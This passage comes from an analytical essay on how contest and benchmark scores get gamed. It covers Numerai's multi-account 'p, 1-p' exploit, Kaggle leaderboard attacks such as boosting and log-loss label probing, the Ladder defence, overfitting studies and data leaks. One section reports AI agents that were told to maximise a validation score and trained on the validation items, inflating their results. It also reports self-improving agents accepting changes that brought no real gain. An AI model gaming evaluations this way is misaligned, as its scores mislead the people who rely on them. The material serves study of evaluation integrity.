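But stakes also reflect how much money people have. In 2023, an entrant replying to Numerai's *Changing Scoring & Payouts Again To MMC Only* calculated that the 50 largest stakes made up 63.3 per cent of the meta-model. Of those 50 stakers, 33 had done worse than average over the past year, and their stakes made up 48.7 per cent of the meta-model. Weighting by stake may still be better than weighting equally, which would give a random entry as much weight as a careful one. The entrant complained that bad models were losing influence too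 slowly and that the weights would take years to correct.

### The "p, 1-p" exploit

Numerai replaced log loss with a correlation score on 13 July 2019 and released new data and a new target at the same time. It did not mention gaming in its announcement, which is quoted in *Numerai changes (June 30, 2019)* (2019). Numerai later explained that it had designed the new data partly to get predictions it could make more money from, which suggests that the old setup suited the fund poorly.

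Later that year, Numerai added a daily bonus for models near the top of its leaderboard. *Numerai tournament changes over MMC ranking and leaderboard bonus elimination* (2020), written by an entrant, dates the bonus to about November and says that a model had to stay in the top 300 to profit from it. Because the bonus rewarded rank, it encouraged risk-taking, as in forecasting contests. Entrants could also earn it without adding much, because Numerai gave everyone an example model that consistently ranked in the top 100, and a slightly altered copy would usually qualify.

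The bonus also let entrants avoid the risk that staking was supposed to impose. Suppose an entrant who knows nothing about stocks submits a set of predictions, *p*, each between 0 and 1, from one account and submits 1 − *p* from another. The second account ranks the stocks in the opposite order, so the two accounts' correlations with the target are equal and opposite. If each account stakes 40 NMR and the first scores 0.1, the first gains 4 NMR and the second loses 4, so the entrant still has 80 NMR. If the predictions are volatile enough, one account will probably climb high on the leaderboard and collect the bonus, while the other pays no matching penalty.

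*Leaderboard Bonus Exploit Uncovered* describes how Numerai caught someone doing something close to this in spring 2020. An account called Madmin had led the staked leaderboard for about two months with a simple, volatile combination of a few features. A staff member preparing a new pay proposal wanted hard evidence against the bonus and noticed a second account, Madmax. Both accounts had begun staking exactly 40 NMR on the same day in October 2019, but their scores were not exact opposites, so the matching stakes were not proof.

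The staff member then found a third account, The_Guy, which had begun with the same stake on the same day. In every round, the scores of the three accounts added up to zero. Three volatile models spread in different directions gave the owner an even better chance than two of getting one to the top. In less than six months, the original 120 NMR had grown to 222, with 167 in Madmin, 38 in The_Guy and 17 in Madmax.

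Numerai first decided to ban the accounts and return only the original 120 NMR. It then let the owner keep the winnings and continue competing, but excluded the accounts from the leaderboard and its bonus for the remaining 100 days. One reason was that the owner had never evened out the stakes again, which Numerai took as a sign of a genuine bet on Madmin. If Madmin scored −0.10 and the other two accounts scored 0.05 each, then with 40 NMR in each account, Madmin's loss of 4 NMR would cancel the others' gains of 2 NMR each. With the later stakes, Madmin would lose 16.7 NMR and the other two would gain less than 3 NMR between them. Numerai also did not want to take back past payments or leave entrants guessing which strategies it would punish, and it accepted that it was responsible for designing a sound pay rule.

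The uneven stakes also make it impossible to tell how much the exploit itself earned. Once Madmin had more at stake than the others, its good rounds brought in more than the others lost, even without a bonus. Numerai did not separate this profit from what the exploit earned.

Numerai had announced the end of the bonus before it proved this case. In *MMC*, the post that set the end date of 9 September 2020, Numerai named the risk of attack as a primary reason, but also noted that the bonus had reached its limit of 250 NMR a day and would shrink relative to stakes as the tournament grew. In *What's new with the Numerai tournament and comments (April 27, 2020)* (2020), a sceptical entrant pointed out that people had discussed the exploit when the bonus began, and called it "a convenient reason" to end a bonus that Numerai could not afford.

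Cost probably did matter, because Numerai had earlier promised to raise the limit as stakes grew. It later let pay per NMR fall once total stakes passed a threshold. In *Announcing new payouts system mini-release*, it explained that it could not keep raising the threshold given exponential growth. But the weakness was real whether or not it was the main reason, and Numerai had created it by adding a reward with no matching penalty.

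### Paying for what an entry adds

Numerai meant MMC to replace the bonus with a measure closer to the goal. For the first version, it drew a random two-thirds of the stakers, scored their combined predictions with and without a given entrant, and averaged the difference over 20 draws. In *MMC(2)*, Numerai announced a revised version that removes the meta-model from the entrant's predictions and scores what is left.

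The current form comes from a question that the founder, Richard Craib, asked in 2023: how much would the meta-model's correlation with the target change if one model's stake grew slightly? Numerai published the resulting calculation. It first rescales the entrant's predictions, *p*, and the meta-model's, *m*, so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If *y* is the target and *r* is the correlation between *p* and *m*, then

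MMC = cov(*y*, *p* − *r* × *m*) = cov(*y*, *p*) − *r* × cov(*y*, *m*),

where cov is the covariance, a measure of how closely two quantities move together.

Suppose the meta-model has a covariance of 0.04 with the target. An exact copy of it gets an MMC of 0.04 − 1 × 0.04 = 0. A less accurate but more original entry, with a covariance of 0.02 with the target and a correlation of 0.2 with the meta-model, gets 0.02 − 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.012. Under the 2024 rule of 0.5 CORR + 2 MMC, the original entry would earn about 3.4 per cent of its stake and the copy 2 per cent, ignoring caps, scaling and a small difference in how Numerai computes CORR. MMC therefore rewards useful information that the other entries lack, and a copy of a good public model earns nothing from it.

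In May 2020 Numerai let entrants choose between pay based on CORR and pay based on twice their MMC. It had calculated that 84 of the top 100 entrants would have earned more under MMC, compared with 37 of those ranked 200 to 300. But those figures came from predictions made when CORR and the bonus decided most of entrants' pay. Once they had a choice, entrants tried to guess which score would do better in the next round, and because CORR had been strong, some of the best contributors were better off avoiding MMC.

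Numerai called this a "metagame" in *MMC Staking Change* and ended it after two months by paying entrants who chose MMC for CORR as well. Entrants had adapted quickly, but the fault was in offering the choice. Even so, Numerai later let entrants decide how heavily MMC counted in their pay, according to a reply in *Question on Staking and Payouts*.

### True Contribution

Even a perfect measure of what an entry adds to the meta-model would not measure what it earns the fund, because Numerai feeds the meta-model into an optimiser, a program that chooses a portfolio within certain limits. One limit is on how heavily the portfolio can depend on any single feature. Numerai warned in *True Contribution Details* that an entrant could bet heavily on a few features and earn large payouts for a while, even though the optimiser would keep most of that bet out of the portfolio. Numerai did not accuse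 anyone of doing so deliberately.

TC estimates how much the portfolio's return would change if an entrant's stake grew slightly. Numerai combines the predictions by stake, runs the optimiser and calculates the return on the resulting portfolio. It then works backwards through these steps to find the effect of each stake. To make the estimate steadier, it repeats the process 100 times, leaving out a random half of the stakes each time, and averages the results. The CoE Numerai Newsletter's *Edition #9* (2022) reported that entrants could stake on TC from 9 April 2022.

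TC also gave opposite entries exactly opposite scores. In the discussion of *True Contribution Details*, someone asked whether the "p, 1-p" trick would work on TC. The reply was that it should not be an issue because the bonus was gone.

This was the closest Numerai had come to scoring the goal itself, but entrants could not calculate TC themselves, so they had trouble working toward it. One entrant had "absolutely no clue why" their model ranked 11th on TC. Craib later criticised TC as a black box that depended on the optimiser's settings, which differed between Numerai's two funds and changed from time to time. At least one entrant saw the opacity as an advantage, because people who can't test their models against a score can't fit them too closely to its past values.

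### A good year for stakers and a poor one for the fund

In 2023 Craib proposed dropping both CORR and TC and paying only for MMC. Stakes had returned an average of 30.65 per cent over a year in which the meta-model and the fund performed poorly. Many large stakers had persistently negative TC, meaning that their predictions were hurting the portfolio. But TC was optional, so they staked on CORR alone and lost little or nothing.

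These stakers could get paid while harming the fund without cheating, because Numerai had let them choose the score that suited them. The 30.65 per cent is not a direct measure of the damage, because Craib acknowledged that Numerai had been deliberately generous to build its community. A bad year in the market may also have widened the gap between stakers and the fund, and Craib's figures cannot separate that effect from the pay rule's.

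Craib hoped that fewer people would stake after the change, because the fund would do better without poor models. Several entrants objected that paying only for MMC would leave everyone "chasing the residuals", the parts of the target that the meta-model had missed. If the meta-model lacked a useful signal, entrants would rush to supply it, the signal would stop paying, and they would move on to the next gap. Without CORR to steady it, the meta-model might swing between a few kinds of prediction. The entrant who made this argument most fully admitted that it was not certain, because the market also keeps changing. Another thought that Numerai should fix the target if accurate predictions did not help the fund.

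Entrants also worried that MMC would penalize original entries when the crowd was wrong, and the formula shows that it can. Suppose the meta-model's covariance with the target is −0.04 in a bad round. An original entry with a covariance of −0.02 and a correlation of 0.2 with the meta-model does half as badly, but its MMC is −0.02 + 0.2 × 0.04 = −0.012, while a copy of the meta-model gets 0. Though unwelcome to the original entrant, this result is consistent with Craib's question, because combining two different wrong forecasts cancels some of their noise and leaves their shared mistake more prominent.

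The rule that took effect on 2 January 2024, 0.5 CORR + 2 MMC, kept some weight on CORR. Numerai explained that MMC was steadier than TC, that entrants could calculate it themselves, and that the fund had performed most steadily when Numerai paid for MMC. It did not say whether the objections had persuaded it to keep CORR.

The argument continued over the new rule. In *MMC staking starts Jan 2, 2024*, a Numerai employee told entrants that an entry with good CORR and no MMC gives the company nothing new. An entrant replied that if the meta-model ever predicted the target perfectly, everyone would have zero MMC, even the people whose models had made it perfect. The employee's point holds for any one entry, but if all the entrants who supply the same signal left together, the meta-model would lose that signal. Paying something for CORR gives them a reason to stay. Another entrant had the impression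 that MMC and CORR scores moved closely together in practice. If so, there would be little separate residual to optimize for.

### The rules of 2026

Numerai changed the weights again on 1 January 2026, to 0.75 CORR + 2.25 MMC, and moved to a new target. Numerai (2026) described the new targets as more consistent but did not explain the weights. On 28 August it switched to a target based on 60 trading days of returns, paying 3 CORR + 15 MMC. The multipliers are much larger partly because the new staking system splits an entrant's money over 64 overlapping rounds, so each round risks only a small part of it. MMC's weight was four times CORR's in 2024, then three times, then five, and returned to four in November. Numerai does not seem to have settled on how much originality should count.

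The rule that took effect with the round of 6 November 2026 pays 8 NCORR + 32 NMMC. NCORR and NMMC are versions of CORR and MMC calculated after neutralising the predictions, which means removing whatever a set of known risks can explain. An entrant can no longer earn much by betting on a risk that many stocks share. Numerai had introduced this scoring in Signals, its sister tournament, because it wanted to reduce long runs of losses and had identified new risks to remove (Numerai, 2026). Market conditions therefore seem to have influenced the change more than gaming did.

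Numerai also planned to cut pay for models whose predictions change too quickly for the fund to trade on. The penalty depends on neutral churn, a measure of how much a model's neutralised predictions differ from its recent ones. If average churn is *c*, the entrant keeps this share of any gain:

min(1, 2 / (1 + exp(10 × (*c* − 0.1)))).

The penalty does not apply up to a churn of 0.1. At 0.2 the entrant keeps about 54 per cent, and at 0.5 less than 4 per cent. The penalty does not change losses. Numerai scheduled it for the round of 14 November but still called it "planned" in its documentation in early December, so it is unclear whether it took effect. Rounds under the November pay rule will not finish until about the end of January 2027.

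The same rule raised the limit on gains to 200 per cent of a round's stake, while the limit on losses stayed at 100 per cent. In theory, this brings back a small version of the "p, 1-p" exploit. Two opposite entries cancel in an ordinary round, but if one has an NCORR of 0.06 and an NMMC of 0.032, it gains about 150 per cent while the other loses 100. The owner of both would profit from extreme rounds and break even in the rest. Scores that high may be too rare to make this worthwhile. The churn penalty also reduces the gain on one entry without reducing the loss on the other, so anyone whose predictions changed quickly would lose money with this strategy.

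## Kaggle leaderboards: inferring hidden answers from scores

In most Kaggle contests, unlike at Numerai, the answers already exist, and entrants receive scores based on them throughout the contest. Kaggle publishes a test set without its labels (the correct answers), and each submission contains a prediction for every item. The public leaderboard typically uses about 30 per cent of the items, and the private leaderboard, which decides the prizes, uses the rest. Kaggle normally mixes the two parts at random, so entrants should not be able to tell which items count towards which ranking.

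Every public score reveals a little about the hidden labels. Suppose a contest has 12,000 yes-or-no labels, of which 4,000 are public, and an entrant resubmits the same predictions with one answer changed. The public accuracy rises by 0.00025 if the new answer is right, falls by 0.00025 if it is wrong, and stays the same if the item is private. Kaggle reports about five decimal places, so the entrant can see which of these happened. Checking every item this way would take up to 12,000 submissions, or more than six years at five a day. Faster methods reveal information about many labels with each score.

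*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) defines adaptive overfitting as overfitting caused by reusing a test set. People choose their models partly by earlier scores on the same items, so the models come to suit those items better than new ones. The amount of adaptive overfitting is the gap between a model's accuracy on the reused items and its accuracy on fresh data of the same kind.

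Analysts can also inflate their scores without trying to cheat. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes an experiment in which an analyst uses held-out data to check which variables correlate with the label, builds a model from those variables, and tests it on the same held-out data. The model appears more accurate than it is because the test data have already influenced the choice of variables.

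### Boosting random guesses

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that raises a public score without trying to solve the problem. The entrant submits many sets of random yes-or-no answers. Each set is right on about half of the public labels, but some do slightly better by luck. The entrant keeps those and takes a majority vote among them on each item. Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, also uses the sets that score below half by flipping all their answers, so that 49 per cent right becomes 51 per cent.

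Let *n* be the number of public labels and *k* the number of submissions. The accuracy of one random set has a standard deviation of 1/(2√*n*) around one half. After the flipping, the average set beats one half by 1/√(2π*n*), which is about 0.6 percentage points when *n* is 4,000. In the majority vote, these small advantages add up in proportion to *k*, while the random part of the vote grows only in proportion to √*k*. As long as *k* is well below *n*, a normal approximation gives the public accuracy of the vote as about

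1/2 + (1/π) × √(*k*/*n*).

With 400 submissions on 4,000 labels, the leaderboard shows an accuracy of about 60 per cent. Accuracy on the private labels stays at 50 per cent because none of the scores depended on them. When Zheng simulated 1,000 submissions on 1,000 labels, the public score rose from 50 to about 80 per cent. The formula gives 82 per cent, which is slightly too high because the number of submissions is no longer small compared with the number of labels.

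Rounding the scores is a weak defence. Blum and Hardt prove that the attack on *n* labels still works when the reported scores are off by as much as 1/√*n*, which is 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 labels. Kaggle's rounding was more than a thousand times finer.

Hardt adapted the attack to the Heritage Health Prize, a Kaggle contest with $3 million in prizes that ran from 2011 to 2013, in which teams predicted how long patients would spend in hospital. This version mixes two different solutions by picking one of their two predictions at random for each patient. It keeps the mixtures that score better than the average of the two solutions, then takes a majority vote among them on which solution to use for each patient. In Hardt's simulation, 700 submissions improved the score from 0.462 to 0.452, enough to climb from 146th place to 6th on the public leaderboard. One real team made 671 submissions,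 so 700 was plausible, but reaching first place took many more.

The simulation was partly hypothetical. Hardt did not have the real answers, so the code in Hardt's notebook, *The Leaderboard Problem*, generates plausible ones from two benchmark scores. It then adds random noise to those answers to make both starting solutions. A real entrant would have needed two good models that differed enough from each other.

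### Reading the answers from log loss

Log loss can reveal more per submission than accuracy, because the penalty on each item depends on the probability the entrant gave to the correct answer. An entrant can therefore choose probabilities that produce a different score for every possible set of answers.

*Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (Whitehill, 2017) gives an example with two items that each belong to one of three categories. For the first item, the entrant assigns the categories probabilities of about 0.135, 0.368 and 0.497, which carry penalties of 2, 1 and 0.70. For the second, the probabilities are about 0.0003, 0.018 and 0.981, with penalties of 8, 4 and 0.02. The reported loss is the average of the penalties for the two items' true categories, and the nine possible averages are all different.

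| | Second item is A | Second item is B | Second item is C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First item is A | 5.00 | 3.00 | 1.01 |
| First item is B | 4.50 | 2.50 | 0.51 |
| First item is C | 4.35 | 2.35 | 0.36 |

If the leaderboard reports a loss of 3, the first item must be A and the second B.

On a real test set, the attacker tests a few items at a time and assigns a probability of one third to each category for the items not yet tested. Each untested item adds ln 3 to the total loss whatever its answer is, while items already worked out add almost nothing. The attacker can subtract these amounts to find the loss on the items being tested. Limited numerical precision restricts how many items the attacker can test in one submission. Six items have 3⁶ = 729 possible sets of answers, and Whitehill found probabilities that kept all 729 losses far enough apart to distinguish. For seven items, which have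 2,187 possible sets, Whitehill found no such probabilities.

Whitehill tried the attack in 2017 on a Kaggle contest to classify cervical scans. In the first stage, entrants could submit five times a day and see their log loss on all 512 test images. After 98 submissions, Whitehill had all 512 labels and a loss of 0.00000, without training a classifier. This earned 4th place out of 848. Others had reached a perfect score earlier, honestly or not, and Kaggle apparently broke the tie by submission time.

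The first stage was mainly for practice. In the second, Kaggle added new images to the test set but based the public leaderboard on the same 512 images, so the perfect score stayed near the top until the contest ended. The final ranking used the whole test set. Whitehill had assigned a probability of one third to every category for each new image, and fell to 225th. Basing the final ranking only on labels that never affected a score returned during the contest defeats both this attack and boosting.

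Whitehill (2018), in a later version of the same paper, notes that some contests on another platform, DrivenData, lacked that precaution and ranked entrants on test items they could query throughout the contest. A temporary high place on a public leaderboard might also help some entrants, such as those looking for a job.

### The Ladder

Private labels protect the prizes but leave the public leaderboard open to manipulation. Blum and Hardt's Ladder limits what the public leaderboard reveals. It shows a new score, rounded to a multiple of a set step, only if a submission beats the entrant's previous best by more than that step. Otherwise it repeats the old score.

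Most random guesses then return no information beyond the fact that they did not set a record. With a step of 0.01, an entrant can set only about 100 records however many submissions they make. A larger step reveals less about the labels but makes the displayed scores coarser. With a suitable step, the displayed score is very likely to stay within roughly

(log *k* / *n*)^(1/3)

of the true accuracy of the entrant's best submission, ignoring constants. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error smaller than about √(log *k* / *n*), even if the entrant fixes every submission in advance.

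The number of submissions therefore matters much less on the Ladder than on an ordinary leaderboard. If an attacker makes 4,000 submissions instead of 40 against 4,000 public labels, the boosting attack's gain on an ordinary leaderboard rises from about 3 percentage points to about 29. The Ladder's error bound grows by only about 30 per cent.

Zheng calculates that the guarantee needs about 1,000 labels for accuracy to within 0.1 and about a million for accuracy to within 0.01, again ignoring constants and logarithms. That much data looks impractical for a contest where small differences decide the ranking, but an ordinary leaderboard may not measure those differences reliably either. Blum and Hardt compared the ten leading public submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, using the private data. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found that only the submissions in 8th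 and 9th place differed significantly from the first.

Multiple accounts are a bigger weakness. The Ladder stores the best score of each account, so a new account has no earlier score to beat. Zheng shows that with *M* accounts the error bound becomes roughly (*M* log *k* / *n*)^(1/3), so a thousand accounts raise it tenfold. Someone who opens a new account for every submission sees every score, and the Ladder then gives no more protection than an ordinary leaderboard. Contests usually forbid multiple accounts, but Numerai's early experience suggests such rules are hard to enforce. Blum and Hardt suggest running one Ladder for each place in the ranking instead of one for each team, which removes the need to know who owns which account.

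Blum and Hardt also offer a version without a fixed step, which accepts a new score if the improvement is larger than its estimated random error. It held up well against boosting, but Zheng found another way to game it. The attacker submits half ones and half zeros, then swaps a single one with a single zero each time. Because the submissions being compared differ in only two answers, the estimated error is very small. If both changes are right, accuracy rises by 2/*n*, which exceeds the required improvement of about 1.4/*n*, so the new score is accepted and the attacker learns two labels at a time.

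Blum and Hardt ran this version on 1,785 real submissions to the photo contest. The resulting rankings were very close to Kaggle's, with only a few small changes among the top ten. This suggests that the Ladder would not have disrupted the contest, but also that there was little overfitting for it to prevent.

### Overfitting in 120 contests

Roelofs and colleagues looked for adaptive overfitting in 120 Kaggle classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. Of these, 34 were scored on accuracy and the rest on four other measures. They compared each submission's public and private scores. If entrants had overfitted, public scores should have kept rising while private scores lagged behind.

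In nearly all the accuracy contests, the public and private scores rose together. Roelofs and colleagues then looked at the top 10 per cent of submissions, whose makers had probably adapted most to the public labels. In a contest on predicting insurance purchases, which had 24,532 submissions, this group's public scores were about one percentage point too high. In a speech recognition contest, the private scores were slightly higher than the public ones. The largest accuracy contest had 35,247 submissions and about 249,000 public labels, and showed little overfitting even at the top. If one attacker had used boosting with the same number of submissions and yes-or-no labels, the public score would have risen to about 12 points above chance.

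A stricter test estimated how often gaps of the observed size would occur if Kaggle had split the test items at random after the predictions were complete. Gaps too large for chance were most common among the top submissions and least common among teams' first submissions. Adaptation would produce this pattern. But with large test sets, even a trivial gap is statistically significant, and many teams use similar models, so the errors in their scores are correlated. Roelofs and colleagues concluded that overfitting may have occurred but was too small to affect the contests' overall conclusions.

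Roelofs and colleagues treated five accuracy contests with larger gaps as outliers. In one, the public and private items did not come from the same random split. Another had about 4,000 items from the brain recordings of only seven people. The other three had a public or private set of 90 to 209 items. Setting these contests aside is reasonable because small sets give noisy scores and the gap shrank among the best submissions. But the boosting formula predicts the most overfitting when there are few labels, so the study is weaker evidence about small contests. The researchers suggest at least 10,000 test items as a safeguard.

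The study also measures scores rather than ranks. When hundreds of submissions have nearly equal public scores, small random differences can reorder them on the private leaderboard even if nobody has overfitted. Public scores can therefore predict private scores well but still predict the winner poorly.

### New test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Kaggle contests last for months, while researchers reuse some benchmarks for years without a private leaderboard. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested two of these benchmarks in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* Models sort photographs into 1,000 categories in ImageNet and small images into ten categories in CIFAR-10. Researchers had competed on both for almost a decade, often tuning their models directly on the test images.

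The team built new test sets by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they collected photographs uploaded to Flickr at around the same time as the originals and paid online workers to check them, which produced 10,000 new images. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 new images from the collection that had supplied the originals. They then ran a wide range of published models on both sets.

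Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. Chance could not explain this, because the margin of error on the new ImageNet set was about one point. Either the models had overfitted to the old images or the new images were harder. Later models lost less accuracy than earlier ones, whereas overfitting should have made them lose more, since they came after more years of tuning on the same images. On average, each extra point of accuracy on the old images came with 1.1 extra points on the new ones for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10.

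The ranking also changed little. AlexNet, a well-known early model, came 64th on both ImageNet sets, and the old set's top model came third on the new one, within a tenth of a point of the leader. When the team used only the easiest images from their pool, the models' accuracies were almost exactly the same as on the original set. The team concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that overfitting was unlikely to explain the drop.

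The finding that later models lost less depends partly on whether the loss is measured in points of accuracy or as a relative increase in error. On CIFAR-10, the best model's accuracy fell from 98.4 to 95.5 per cent, while an older method's fell from 85.6 to 73.1. The best model lost far fewer points, but its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6 to 4.5 per cent, while the older method's slightly less than doubled. The stable ranking is stronger evidence because it is the same by either measure. It shows that the benchmarks still identified the better models, but not how accurate those models would be on new photographs.

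*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), a paper by people who run contests, says that its authors had expected worse and were "deeply surprised" by these results.

### Why ordinary use does so little damage

Kaggle entrants have little reason to boost their public scores, because those scores don't win money. This lack of incentive cannot be the whole explanation, because researchers benefited from high scores on ImageNet and the ranking there still remained accurate.

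Similarity between models is another likely reason. The boosting attack depends on thousands of unrelated guesses, but real image classifiers tend to get the same images right and wrong, so testing a hundred of them gives far fewer than a hundred independent chances of a lucky score. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) shows in theory and in experiments that this similarity allows a test set to be reused more before models overfit to it. Two models that agree on 85 per cent of images can still differ in accuracy by as much as 15 points.

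Having many categories may also help, since it makes a test set harder to overfit. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers often protect the test set by habit. Researchers who change course only when a new model clearly beats the previous best are in effect following the Ladder.

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) propose that successful methods are simple to describe. A short list of standard choices, such as the type of model and the size of each training batch, cannot hold details about thousands of individual test items. They tested this with AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus, which searched for good models on eight datasets and received a validation score after each attempt. Scores on separate data rose along with the validation scores on all eight datasets.

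Another agent then summarised each improved method in at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). A fresh agent, given only this summary and the training data, rebuilt the model. In 38 of 41 cases, the rebuilt model scored no more than 5 per cent worse than the original. The searching agents also did at least as well when they were told only whether each attempt had beaten the best so far, and not its score. This feedback is an even stricter form of the Ladder, and the result suggests that the agents made little use of the small score differences that a boosting attack depends on.

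The result changed when Bertran and colleagues gave agents the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means. Some agents trained on the validation items, and in 38 of 102 cases the validation result was more than 10 per cent better than the result on separate data. Fresh agents working from short summaries could not reproduce any of those 38 results. The experiments support the explanation, at least for AI agents. However, the agents' language model may have seen some of these well-known datasets during its training, although Bertran and colleagues give reasons to think this had little effect.

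### Newer evidence

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly agrees that careless reuse does little harm, but identifies conditions in which it does more. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) analysed automated searches for good model settings and found no overfitting from the search in about 60 per cent of them. Averaging the score over several splits of the data, instead of using one, substantially reduced the problem in the rest.

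Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, deliberately tuned models on test data, which is normally against the rules. They trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks and compared settings chosen on the test set with settings chosen on separate validation data. Tuning on the test set always raised the average score, by 0.1 to 2.8 percentage points, but in 35 of 40 cases the increase was smaller than the ordinary variation between repeated runs.

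When every model had this advantage, the ranking hardly changed and the best model always stayed first. This fits the earlier point that inflation common to all entrants does not change the winner. The result was unfair when only one model had the advantage, because 18 of the 40 models overtook a rival they would otherwise have trailed. But Fregonara and colleagues chose the settings at random, without learning from earlier scores, so they measured selection more than adaptation. They acknowledge that a search that learns as it goes could overfit more.

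Self-improving AI agents, which propose changes to themselves and keep the ones that raise a score, may be such a case. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) reports that existing methods accepted changes that brought no real improvement, and that one of them did so 71 times even with 10,000 evaluation items. A method designed for repeated use of the same items avoided these mistakes and still improved the agents. Compared with Bertran's agents, these results suggest that a large test set and honest intentions don't always keep a score accurate.

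The Ladder is less effective for benchmarks that report several scores. It works because few submissions can set a new record on one scale. If users can weight ten tasks however they like, many more submissions can be the best by some weighting, and each new record reveals something about the hidden answers. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) prove that the amount of test data needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of tasks, until it reaches the square root of the number of submissions, the level needed without the Ladder.

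They also ran a form of boosting on four language-model benchmarks with five to ten tasks each. Each submission was a router, which used a random rule to choose which of two existing models answered each question. After up to 32,768 submissions, the attacker combined the successful rules by majority vote. When the leaderboard revealed only new records in the overall score, the final router came first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in 48.5 per cent of trials. The figure rose to 95.2 per cent when the leaderboard also showed the task scores of every router that beat each earlier submission on at least one task.

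Requiring a clear improvement, as the Ladder does, helped much more when there was only one score. On one benchmark with a required margin of half a percentage point, false winners fell to 8.4 per cent with a single score but only to 66.8 per cent with separate task scores. Allouah and Duchi do not know how often this problem occurs in ordinary model development. Few developers would submit thousands of random routers, but a company that privately tests many variants of a model also has many chances to get a lucky score.

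## Kaggle data leaks: how one flaw spreads through a contest

A private leaderboard keeps entrants from winning prizes with labels they inferred from scores, but it does not protect against leaks, which are information in the contest data that reveals the answers and would be absent in real use. DataRobot, a machine-learning software company, gives the example of a lender predicting which applicants will default. If the data include whether a collections agency contacted each borrower, a model can look almost perfect, but the lender would not have that information when deciding on a loan. Such a leak would raise public and private scores alike, so the close match between them in most Kaggle contests is not evidence that leaks are rare.

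The usual account of leaks comes from Kaufman, Rosset and Perlich, who ask whether a modeller could legitimately have the information when making a real prediction. *Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests* (2015), which cites their work, describes leakage as inadvertent and hard to detect. It calls flaws in the data "static" leakage, as distinct from "dynamic" leakage, in which the scores returned to competitors reveal labels.

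Some entrants benefit from leaks unintentionally. Many calculate averages or scaling factors from the training items and the unlabelled test items together, so their models contain information about the items used to test them. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (2022) examined two Kaggle contests and found that entrants often gained from this.

How much a leak raises a model's score depends on the kind of leak. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) compared models with and without five kinds of leak on the same data. One involved target encoding, which replaces a category, such as a postcode, with the average answer for its members. If that average includes test answers, even a meaningless category can raise the score. The effect is larger when categories are small, since the average for a category with one member is that member's answer.

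Other entrants knowingly exploit a leak but tell the organisers or their rivals, whereas cheats break the rules and hide it. Both groups can use much the same technique. In two contests, for example, the winners looked up answers on the website that had supplied the data.

### The Social Network Challenge: finding the users on Flickr

Kaggle ran the IJCNN 2011 Social Network Challenge from 8 November 2010 to 11 January 2011 to promote research on predicting links between people. The organisers had copied part of the contact network of Flickr, a photo-sharing site, and replaced the users' names with random numbers. Entrants received 8,960 possible links, half real and half invented, and estimated the probability that each was real.

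During the contest, someone revealed on its forum that the data came from Flickr. In *Link Prediction by De-anonymization*, Narayanan, Shi and Rubinstein (2011) don't say when this was posted, but they began copying Flickr's network themselves in mid-December. They then matched accounts in their copy to accounts in the contest data by the pattern of links between them. The most popular accounts in one network were mostly the most popular in the other, and they paired ten of these by comparing how much their followers overlapped. They identified more accounts by their links to those already matched.

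In its final entry, the team looked up 57 per cent of the test links this way and got nearly 99 per cent of them right. It settled another 19 per cent by checking several possible matches for each account, and used ordinary machine learning for the rest. The contest scored entries by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen real link gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. The team won with 0.981, ahead of 0.969 for the runners-up, who used only link prediction.

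The winners have no score that was unaffected by the leak. Their machine-learning model alone scored 0.953 on the whole test set, too low to beat the runners-up, and even that score was inflated because the model had trained on some of the recovered answers.

Once they had a clear lead, Narayanan and colleagues told the organisers about their method and offered to withdraw. The organisers accepted the method and noted its novelty. The winners' account gives no date for this exchange and mentions no other team among the 119 that used the same method. If no other team used it, the leak changed the winner but not the order of the other teams.

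### Santander: a pattern that hundreds of teams used

In 2018 the bank Santander offered $60,000 in prizes for predicting the value of customers' transactions. The training data had 4,459 rows and almost 5,000 columns, all labeled with unreadable codes and arranged in random order. Muir (2019) recalls in *Beating The Best* that hundreds of entrants had errors of 1.6 to 1.7 when one participant reached 0.70.

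The data contained overlapping pieces of the same customers' histories. Suppose a customer's successive values are 5, 8, 3, 9 and 4. One row shows 5, 8 and 3, and the entrant has to predict the value two steps later, which is 4. Another row starts two steps after the first and shows 3, 9 and 4. Anyone who puts the columns in order and notices the overlap can read the answer from the later row, which would not exist yet in real use.

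Muir also sees the rebuilt histories as a real guide to customers' behaviour. A bank does know what its customers did in the past, so this is a fair reason to use the earlier rows, but not the others. Guts (2018), in *Target Leakage in Machine Learning*, cites the contest as proof that hiding column names does not make data anonymous.

Entrants learned from an announcement that the host would continue the contest "as is", without explaining the possible leak. Meanwhile some entrants published code, others adopted it, and clusters of similar scores formed and shifted on the leaderboard. Muir gives no dates for the launch, the discovery of the pattern, its publication or the announcement.

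CLIST, a site that collects contest results, lists the contest under 20 August 2018, probably its closing date. It shows an error of 0.53 for 36th place and 0.60 for 469th, so at least 469 of the 4,484 teams beat the 0.70 that had once led by a wide margin. According to Muir, an elaborate combination of standard models reached only about 1.53, so nearly all of those 469 teams, about a tenth of the field, had probably used the pattern. The true share may be much higher, because lower-ranked teams could have used it too.

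### PetFinder: answers hidden in code

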